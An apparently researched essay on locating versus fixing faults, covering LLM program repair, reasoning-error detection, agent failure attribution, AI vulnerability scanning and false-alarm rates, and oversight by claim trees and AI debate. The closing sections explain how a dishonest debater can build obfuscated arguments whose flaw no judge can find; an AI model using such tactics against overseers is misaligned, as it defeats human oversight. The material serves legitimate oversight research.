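Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, used the same 500 problems to find out how much a model gains from knowing where a bug is. They gave GPT-5-mini the written description of each bug with each of 61 combinations of files, functions and lines in turn, taking the true locations from the developers' fixes. The model had one attempt at each bug under each combination and couldn't run any code.

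| Given with the bug description | Bugs fixed, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No code | 18 |
| The faulty files | 281 |
| The faulty files, functions and lines | 299 |
| The same, plus related files and functions chosen by a model | 317 |

Even when given the exact location of each bug, the model left 201 unfixed. Telling it the functions and lines as well as the files let it fix only 18 more bugs, and some of that gain may be chance, since it had a single attempt at each. The best result came from marking the exact lines but showing the model more of the surrounding program, though adding more lines around the fault often made results worse.

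The jump from 18 to 281 is weak evidence that finding the right file is most of the job, because the model that received no files saw no code at all and had to repair programs it couldn't read. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) cites an experiment by Al Awad and Ivanov with a more realistic baseline. Models fixed 44.7 percent of bugs without being told a location, about 49 percent with predicted files, and 52.4 percent with the true ones. Knowing the true files raised the fix rate by about eight percentage points, but nearly half the bugs remained unfixed.

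A bug in the algebra library SymPy shows why knowing where a fault is may not be enough to fix it. The library gave the distance between the points (2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) as 1 instead of √5 because it ignored the third coordinate. GPT-5-mini edited the same lines under two of the combinations that Sepidband and colleagues compared. With only the faulty function marked, it treated the missing coordinate as zero, which was correct. When it also received related geometry functions, it made the program reject points with different numbers of coordinates. Both changes are reasonable, and someone who knows only where the fault is can't tell which one the library's users want.

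### Editing the fault or starting again

A targeted repair can succeed for reasons mostly unrelated to its target. A small edit may break less than a large one, and any second attempt has some chance of working. Jha separated these explanations with a control modeled on the medical placebo.

Three open models with 26 to 32 billion parameters wrote short Python programs, and Jha collected 488 that failed their full set of tests. Where possible, each model then made 16 more attempts in each of three ways:

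- It wrote a new program from the original problem, without seeing the failed one.
- It rewrote the lines with the highest Ochiai score and left the rest alone.
- It rewrote the same number of lines at a random place elsewhere in the program, which served as the placebo.

The second method couldn't be used for most of the failures. Only 44 of the 488 programs (9 percent) both failed a test that an ordinary user would have had and produced a usable ranking. Another 212 failed only hidden tests, which a user wouldn't have. Jha therefore used some of the hidden tests to compute the ranking too, which raised the number of usable programs to 177 but gave localization more information than would be available in practice.

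| | New program | Suspicious lines | Random lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 10.1% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Programs fixed at least once in 16 attempts | 49 | 12 | 2 |
| Attempts that left the program unchanged | 10.2% | 48.9% | 41.4% |

Starting again was more than twice as likely to succeed as editing the suspicious lines. In nearly half of their targeted edits, the models wrote the same code again, which Jha attributes to the surrounding code leading them back to it. Letting them rewrite about five lines instead of one prevented most of these repeats, but starting again still succeeded more often.

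The result was clear for both Qwen models and absent for Gemma 4. Jha then ran a fourth model, Mistral Small, on 62 programs, and its new programs succeeded 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for its targeted edits. Across the first three models together, suspicious lines did better than random ones. Jha calls this difference suggestive, and it wasn't statistically reliable for any model alone.

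The experiment is good evidence against one common way of repairing short programs. But a new program took only about 371 tokens on average, compared with 22 for a targeted edit, and rewriting a 400,000-line service to stop a double charge would be impractical. The ranking can also be wrong, as in the example of the harmless log entry, so we can't tell from Jha's results how well the models would have done with the true location.

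### Mistakes in written reasoning

The strongest early evidence that locating a fault is harder than fixing it came from simpler tasks. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them. Most solutions contained a mistake, and the researchers had the first one in each marked.

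In one solution, the model had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. It correctly placed "credulity" first and "hypochlorite" second, then compared the two words beginning with "p", but when it reassembled the list in the fourth step, it left out "hypochlorite". People need no special knowledge to spot this, and the annotators agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five language models, identified the right step, or correctly found no mistake, only 52.9 percent of the time.

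Tyen and colleagues then tested correction separately. They told a model where its first mistake was and had it continue from there. Its answers improved on all five kinds of puzzle, and few answers that had been right became wrong. But a model told that its first mistake is in step 4 also learns that steps 1 to 3 are sound, so it knows how much of its work to keep.

Checking each step separately helped the models find more mistakes, but it also led them to reject more solutions that were sound, probably because every extra check is another chance for a false alarm. The same applies when 60 copies of a model each search ten pages of a file.

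Newer models have closed much of the gap. These are results on the same puzzles from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*:

| Mistakes correctly located | GPT-4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 83% |
| Arithmetic | 44% | 91% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62% | 92% |
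| Sorting words | 35% | 64% |

OpenAI trained o3, unlike GPT-4, to reason at length before it answers. The 2023 finding was therefore largely about the models of the time, at least for puzzles this simple.

*ProcessBench* (2024) extends the test to 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. A model has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that every step is right. The score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and on those without, so a model can't do well by flagging everything. According to the summary in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the reasoning model o1-mini did better than GPT-4o in the first results.

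Human annotators also found many mistakes in solutions whose final answers were correct. At least one step was wrong in 3.5 percent of such solutions to the easiest problems and 51.8 percent of those to the hardest. Someone who checked only the answers would have accepted all of them, and would have accepted the solution to the sorting puzzle too, because "hypochlorite" was back in its proper place in the final list. When the answer is wrong, someone who checks only the answer learns that there is a mistake but not where it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes a mistake from its later symptoms in this way.

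### Which agent, and which step

When a team of AI agents fails at a long task, the mistake that caused the failure can come much earlier. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 such teams. For each run, a model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest error that caused the failure. The best method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step only 14.2 percent.

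Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the faulty step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. If four agents take 15 steps each, a random guess has a one-in-four chance of naming the right agent and a one-in-sixty chance of naming the right step. But someone who wants to restart the run just before the mistake needs to know the step.

The right answer is also harder to establish than in a sorting puzzle, because someone reading the record must judge which of several errors was decisive. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, mostly avoids this problem. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, though an inserted error may be easier or harder to notice than a natural one. Users of the dataset also have to remove leftover information that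 would reveal where the errors were inserted, as *BLADE* (2026) did.

Methods for locating faults improved during 2026. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) used a small program that generates no text. The program was better at finding the decisive step in Who&When than methods based on language models, and took 79 percent less time than the fastest of them. But in October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported that every method it compared was still markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent responsible.

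For these long runs, a targeted repair can work better than starting again. Jha cites an experiment by Luan and colleagues on 536 failures of agent teams. Redoing everything after a chosen point repaired about 20 percent of the failures, compared with 7 percent for running the team again from the start. These agents could change everything after that point, while Jha's own models had to fit a few new lines between fixed pieces of code.

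### When locating is the harder half

Locating the fault was harder than fixing it in the double-charge example, and took far longer than changing the function. The failed runs in Who&When have the same difficulty, because the failure appears at the end and almost any earlier step could have caused it. In both cases there is a lot to search, and the symptom gives little indication of where to begin.

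Each bug in SWE-bench Verified comes with a written description, and Sepidband and colleagues cite methods that find the right files more than 90 percent of the time. When given those files, GPT-5-mini fixed only 56 percent of the bugs. For that model, deciding what to change was harder than finding the file. In Jha's short programs, knowing the fault's location helped little because the models could easily rewrite the whole program.

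The relative difficulty of locating and fixing a fault also changes as models improve, so measurements of it go out of date quickly. The models that could hardly find mistakes in simple puzzles in 2023 have successors that usually can. Almost all of these experiments begin after somebody has noticed a failure. The bugs came with a failing test or a description of the problem, and every run in Who&When had already gone wrong. Someone inspecting a program for security flaws may have no failure to start from, and the program may have no flaw at all.

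## Finding security flaws in a whole program and in one function

A program can contain a security flaw for decades without failing a test. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a new model had found old flaws in widely used operating systems. AISLE, a security company, replied that small, cheap models could recognize the same flaws. Semgrep, another security company, objected that models mostly missed them unless someone pointed to the right place. All three had a commercial interest in how hard such flaws are to find, because AISLE and Semgrep sell software that finds flaws in code and Anthropic sells models.

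### How Mythos Preview searched

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the new model, which it gave only to selected partners, to look for security flaws. Each copy of the model could read a program's source code, run the program and experiment with it. Anthropic essentially asked each copy to find a security flaw, and assigned each a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same flaw.

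The model also rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the copies searched the files in order from highest to lowest rating. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that handles logins or reads data from the internet might get a 5. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important, and human specialists checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

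One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, and they also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw.

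Checking a suspected flaw took much less work than finding one because most of these flaws were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports the error when this happens. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced 112 such reports about the Firefox browser, and every one was real. Confirming a flaw this way is easier than finding it, just as confirming that 83 divides 8051 is easier than finding 83. But the tool can't detect other kinds of flaw, such as code that lets one customer delete another's project without crashing. It also can't show that a file has no flaw, because the test that would trigger it may never have run.

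### Eight small models and one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, tested small models on two of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. The first was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. A FreeBSD function copied part of an incoming network message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fit. Fort gave eight models this function and told them the data, including its length, came from the network. All eight found the flaw in a single reply, without tools. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

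The OpenBSD flaw was harder to recognize. It begins with a missing check, which is harmful only because the code compares numbers that wrap around, as an old odometer does after 999,999. Even with a hint to consider the wraparound, only one of the eight models' answers explained the whole flaw. One other came close, and another described the code as sound.

Fort concludes that the system around a model, which selects the code and checks the findings, matters more than the model. He acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow down the code for them anyway. A system might be able to do that, but in these tests someone who already knew about the flaws chose the functions and wrote the hints.

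After Fort published the results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, which checked the length. The model still reported a flaw. Fort then repeated the test several times on both versions.

| Model | Flawed function: found the flaw | Repaired function: false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
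| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 20 of 20 | 13 of 19 |

Three of the models reported a flaw in all six runs, whether or not the function had one, so their reports couldn't help someone decide whether this function was safe. The usual mistake was to argue that the message's length could be negative and so pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores that length as a number that can't be negative.

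Large models also raise false alarms. Fort gave more than 25 models a short program that appears to contain a textbook flaw but discards the user's input before it can do harm. Several small models recognized this, while many larger ones called the program dangerous. Fort ran much of this test in 2025, and some newer models, including Opus 4.6, passed it.

### The whole file or only the function

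Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared two of the test conditions described earlier, though its version of the whole task was a single file. Five models received either the entire file or only the function with the flaw, along with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs in each condition. The results for the FreeBSD flaw were:

| Runs out of 8 | Whole file: flaw was the main finding | Whole file: flaw was a secondary finding | Function only: explained part of the mechanism |
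|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 2 or 3 |

These results don't fully support Semgrep's summary that none of the models found the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD mechanism in every run when they saw only the function, and Gemini recognized the general nature of the flaw. No model earned the top score, which also required a detail about the size of the overflow. For DeepSeek, Semgrep's run-by-run table shows three partial successes, its totals show two, and its text describes the runs as misses or empty replies.

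Narrowing the file to one function also helped Opus 4.6 with the OpenBSD flaw. It missed the flaw in all eight runs with the whole file, but with the function alone it identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time, and all three once. Gemini never found it in either condition. So models other than Mythos Preview could recognize much of both flaws, but they depended heavily on being shown the right function.

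Even giving the models the whole FreeBSD file was a large hint, because it ruled out more than 99.9 percent of the code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The file has 1,653 lines, and the kernel has about 7.5 million. The test also revealed that there was something to find, and Semgrep didn't test how often the models would raise a false alarm over a repaired file.

### Searching every file

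AISLE's next test gave no hint about where to look. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that gives every file in a program to a cheap model. The model first writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. It then looks for flaws, using instructions and examples that cover common memory errors. Finally, models review each finding several times and can search the rest of the program for related code.

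The scanner needs no hint because it checks everywhere, like the teacher who gave 24 children one prime each. But a child who calculates correctly never reports that a prime divides 8051 when it doesn't, whereas a model often reports flaws in sound code. Searching everywhere therefore shifts much of the work from finding the right file to separating real flaws from false alarms.

Fort first tried the scanner on the whole FreeBSD file. Across six models, it found the old flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired version. That one wrong report doesn't include false alarms about anything else in the file. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three of its runs with the scanner, but in only two of eight in Semgrep's test. The scanner's briefing and its advice about memory errors may explain the difference. That advice was general enough to use on other programs in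 the same language, so it isn't the same as pointing to the flaw.

Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest current model. The scan took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and he examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, with help from coding assistants. Several were real flaws. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

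This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws without being told where to look. An expensive model has to be run on fewer files. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD cost up to $20 each on average, and at that price one run for each of FreeBSD's 35,000 files would cost up to $700,000.

The scan doesn't show how many flaws the cheap model missed. Fort reports no exact count of real flaws among the 30 to 40 findings, and he didn't examine the remaining hundreds. The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with a more complex system. Fort's published tests of the scanner also don't include the subtler OpenBSD flaw from Anthropic's announcement. A scanner that reads each file separately may also miss flaws that depend on two files, though searching for related code can help it find some of them.

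### An independent rerun

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on the part of FreeBSD that contained the old flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. The researcher sells a course on the method, but published the results and the code.

With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner reported 157 possible flaws, and 30 passed its automatic review. clearbluejar checked all 30 against the source code. One was a real fault that could leave parts of the system waiting for each other forever, but it was unrelated to the target flaw. The model had examined the function containing the target flaw but dismissed the flaw because it hallucinated a length check.

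A second model, GPT-OSS-20b, produced 173 possible flaws, of which 21 passed review. The model found the target flaw, but the scanner dropped it because its three reviews came out uncertain, valid and uncertain.

Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar reran the scan on the file containing the flaw, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17. GPT-OSS's reviews kept it in 11 of 14 further tries. One run is therefore a poor measure of what a model can do. But clearbluejar knew which file to scan again. Someone who didn't would have to repeat the scan on all 50 files, and each repetition could add new false alarms.

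clearbluejar then added a reachability check. The same model had to trace each finding back to a point where outside data enters the program, and reject it if an outsider couldn't reach the faulty code or if another check already made it safe. This reduced Gemma's 30 findings to five and GPT-OSS's 21 to four. Gemma's 30 didn't include the target, so clearbluejar gave it to the check separately, and the check kept it five times out of five.

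The reachability check makes the list much easier to review, but clearbluejar designed it after reading the false alarms it was meant to remove, so it may work less well on other code. The five findings it kept also seem to have been false alarms, which suggests that it removed the one real fault. That could be reasonable if no outsider could trigger the fault, but someone looking for ordinary bugs would want it on the list.

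Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and security company, used the model on more than 50 of its own code repositories. It found that a single agent could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line program before running out of room for what it had read. In Cloudflare's system, one agent therefore maps the program and writes an initial list of narrow tasks, and about 50 others work on them at once. Separate agents then check whether each finding is a real bug and whether an attacker could reach it. Cloudflare reports that models answer these two questions better separately than together.

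### How many false alarms to expect

The false positive rate is the share of sound items that a checker wrongly flags. Suppose a program has *N* functions, *k* of them flawed, and a scanner flags each flawed function with probability *d* and each sound one with probability *f*. The expected number of false alarms is *f*(*N* − *k*), and the share of alarms that are real is roughly:

dk / (dk + f(N − k))

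With one flaw among 10,000 functions and a scanner that always finds it, the formula gives these results:

| False positive rate | Expected false alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (13 of 19) | about 6,800 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | about 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 1 in 2 |

If each alarm takes a reviewer 15 minutes, 6,800 alarms take 1,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work, while 100 take 25 hours. A scanner that correctly passes 99 percent of sound functions can therefore be useful, even though almost all of its alarms are still false. The expected number of false alarms doesn't depend on how well the scanner finds the flaw, so even a perfect score on flawed functions can't be used to estimate how long reviewers will spend on false alarms.

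The rate of 68 percent comes from Fort's runs on the repaired FreeBSD function, and it overstates the problem for ordinary code. The repaired function still copies network data into a fixed-size buffer and differs from the flawed one mainly by a single check, while most functions do nothing that looks so dangerous. Fort's prompt also drew attention to the network data, and all 19 runs used the same function. The runs test whether a model can recognize a repair in a hard case, and they don't estimate the rate for a whole program.

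The two scans of FreeBSD suggest how much the rate of false alarms can vary. In clearbluejar's first run, 29 false alarms passed the review for about 50 files, more than one for every two files. At that rate, the whole kernel would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Fort's scan of 35,000 files left only hundreds of findings, fewer than three per 100 files. Fort used a different model, and clearbluejar's 50 files contain more code that looks dangerous because they handle network messages.

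Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, often with words such as "possibly" or "could in theory". Having a second model check the findings can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes. But if both make the same mistake, such as treating a length as possibly negative, the second model won't catch the error. Cloudflare tries to reduce this overlap by giving the second agent a different model and different instructions, and by not letting it report findings of its own.

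### How much a hint helps

Two academic benchmarks measure the value of hints on larger collections of real flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could find and repair 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For the repair tasks, the agents received details of the flaw. They had up to three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Found a known flaw | Repaired a flaw it was told about |
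|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Every agent in these 2025 results found it much harder to find flaws than to repair them. The measured gap may be somewhat too large, because an agent could find a real flaw outside the collection and still fail the test. Newer models would probably find more of the flaws.

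Without hints, the agents together found flaws worth $9,700 in rewards. When the researchers told them the general type of flaw, such as a missing permission check, the total rose to $18,705. Security specialists list fewer than 1,000 such types, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could try them one after another. This would also be an exhaustive search, but through types of flaw instead of files. It would need no special knowledge of the program, but it could multiply the cost and the number of false alarms by hundreds.

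*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. The typical program had about 387,000 lines, and the typical repair changed seven of them. In the main task, an agent receives the program and a short description of the flaw, including its approximate location, and must write a test that triggers it. GPT-4.1 succeeded about 9 percent of the time with the description and 3.5 percent without it. The second figure understates the model's ability to find flaws in general, because only the intended flaw counted.

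In 2025 the best result on CyberGym's main task, which gives the model a description of the flaw, was 22 percent. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models now find over 85 percent of CyberGym's flaws, up from under 20 percent at the beginning of 2025. The earlier figure matches results on the main task, so the new score probably measures how well models find a flaw that somebody has already described, rather than how well they search a program that may have no flaw.

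CyberGym also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects without any description. The models found 25 confirmed, previously unknown flaws, of which GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven. Models could therefore find new flaws in 2025, even though they missed most of the known ones.

Repairing a flaw can also be harder than BountyBench's results suggest. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 six recent, complex flaws to repair. The researchers counted a repair only if it blocked every known way to use the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved, whereas BountyBench checked each repair against one known attack and a limited set of tests. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes to the flaw or satisfying the tests without removing its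 cause. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, chose difficult cases, so their results don't measure the success rate on ordinary flaws.

### More reports than people can check

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its search had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which its reviewers had examined only about 6,000. It described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them. Maintainers of open-source projects can join Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* service to get reports sooner, but no person has reviewed these reports, so the maintainers have to check them themselves.

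The total had grown to 37,966 by November 2, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's public record covered 7,349 of these:

| Status in the public record | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

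VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind Poireault's article, compares these figures with September's. In the two months between them, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, but the number marked fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck, which sells security products, calls the result a failure.

The record probably undercounts the fixes. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and a search by VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number the record marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, adds that the record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. The low number of fixes therefore suggests a shortage of reviewers and maintainers more than a failure to find real flaws.

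Maintainers can be left with a lot of checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a decision. Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of the findings it has assessed are real. At that rate, one would expect only one or two false reports among the 25 that Stenberg had decided.

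The two results don't have to conflict, since curl is a single project and people have searched it for flaws many times. Suppose a scanner is run on two programs of the same size, and in each it finds every flaw and raises 20 false alarms. If the first program has 80 flaws, four in five reports will be real. If earlier searches have left only five flaws in the second, one in five will be real, even though the scanner is equally accurate on both.

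## Checking an argument one step at a time

One bad step can ruin a long argument, just as it can a large program, even if all the other steps are sound. An overseer who can't follow the whole argument might still be able to judge whether the evidence for a single step supports it. In 2020 Ought tested whether many people, each judging one step, could together tell true claims from false ones.

### Claims about film reviews

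An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a claim tree, which supported it with several subclaims and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. Another expert who had read the review added quotes meant to undermine each step.

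The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step at a time. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given the quotes. Others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Ought combined their answers using a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree passes.

The judges often disagreed about a step, so Ought had to decide which answer to use and how high that answer had to be for the step to pass. For instance, it could sort the answers from lowest to highest, take the one a quarter of the way up, and pass the step if it was above 50 percent.

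Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed the 49 trees that had at least four judgements for every step. It compared the full trees (depth 2) with the main claim alone (depth 0) and with the main claim and a few quotes (depth 1). Its priority was to avoid accepting false claims. After seeing the data, it chose the settings for each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 percent of the accepted claims true.

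| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotes (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| One step of a full tree (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first two rows add up to 51, apparently because they include two trees that lacked enough judgements for the third.

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, so 0.69 is a modest result. It also depended on the settings. At the best setting for full trees, a single judge's very low answer was usually enough to reject a claim. When Ought instead accepted a claim only if the 25th-percentile answer among its judges was above 50 percent, accuracy fell to 0.59. The results also don't show that full trees work better than a few quotes, because the difference between 0.65 and 0.69 is small and some judges of the full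 trees had more text to read.

Larger trees would give the judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If every claim rests on three subclaims, a tree of depth 2 has four steps, while a tree of depth 5, which Ought hoped to try eventually, has 121.

### Why the judges went wrong

Ought examined the errors at the setting with 0.59 accuracy, where nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. For eight of the nine false claims, the judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

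One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. None of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics, and the judges didn't notice the gap, much as the models in AbsenceBench often failed to notice missing lines. The opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and no quote could show what was missing.

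Other evidence was spread too widely to quote. Another false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Several remarks in the review, including one that a member of the group has finished college, make clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. But a review might have 5,000 characters and a rebuttal only 200, so the expert could not quote enough of these remarks to correct the impression.

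The same limit contributed to the failure of some true claims. One reviewer conveyed a good opinion of a film by describing at length how its heroine suffers rude strangers until she snaps. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, though the whole paragraph is clearly favourable. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and subclaims and chose the quotes also contributed substantially to eight of the twelve failures of true claims.

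Before any judge started, these experts, who knew the whole review, had picked out the few hundred characters that mattered and split the argument into steps. They were also Ought employees who understood the purpose of the experiment and had been told to write claims that suited trees of depth 2. The experiment therefore can't show whether people without the full review could have built the trees. Even with this help, the judges often got it wrong, so unlike in many of the earlier examples, the pieces were still hard after somebody else had chosen them.

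### Debate

Under Ought's rule, somebody has to judge every step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for a judge to look at only one. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, so if one makes a false argument, the other has a reason to find its weakest point and direct the judge there.

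Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says that 95 of them are no greater than 500 and the other 74 are above it. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice has to split that range too, and Bob again picks the half with the wrong count. After about ten rounds she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 777 is prime. The judge divides it by 3 and Bob wins. The judge has done some addition and one division, and did not have to count the primes.

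Irving and colleagues prove that debates of this kind could in theory settle a very wide range of problems, such as finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Someone still has to locate the error, but debate assigns that work to a debater who has an incentive to do it and may be able to. In the example, Bob has to know how many primes are in each half.

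Success with real debaters and judges depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that recognized handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time. This fell to 74.4 percent if the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Both debaters could also simulate thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, so the honest one had the information and computation it needed to find a revealing pixel.

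### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before judges who knew little physics. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which wouldn't know how the debate had continued. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could play the copy.

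They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that something is wrong but neither knows where.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct, in formal logic, an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true. She argues that A is true, and that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these steps is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then defends each step in the same way, with a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and even she doesn't know which.

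Suppose, for simplicity, that the argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. If Bob can't locate it either, he can only pick a step at random. He can truthfully say that some step is wrong, but this convinces nobody, because a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument. A judge who initially thought the argument was 50 percent likely to be sound should raise that to only 50.03 percent after finding one randomly chosen step correct. The judge would have to check 500 different steps to have a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw.

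The weakest-link rule fails here too. A judge who knew only that one of the 1,000 steps was false would rate each step 99.9 percent likely to be true. Every step would pass, and the rule would accept a conclusion that is certainly false.

Two debaters can know that an argument has a flaw without knowing where it is. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

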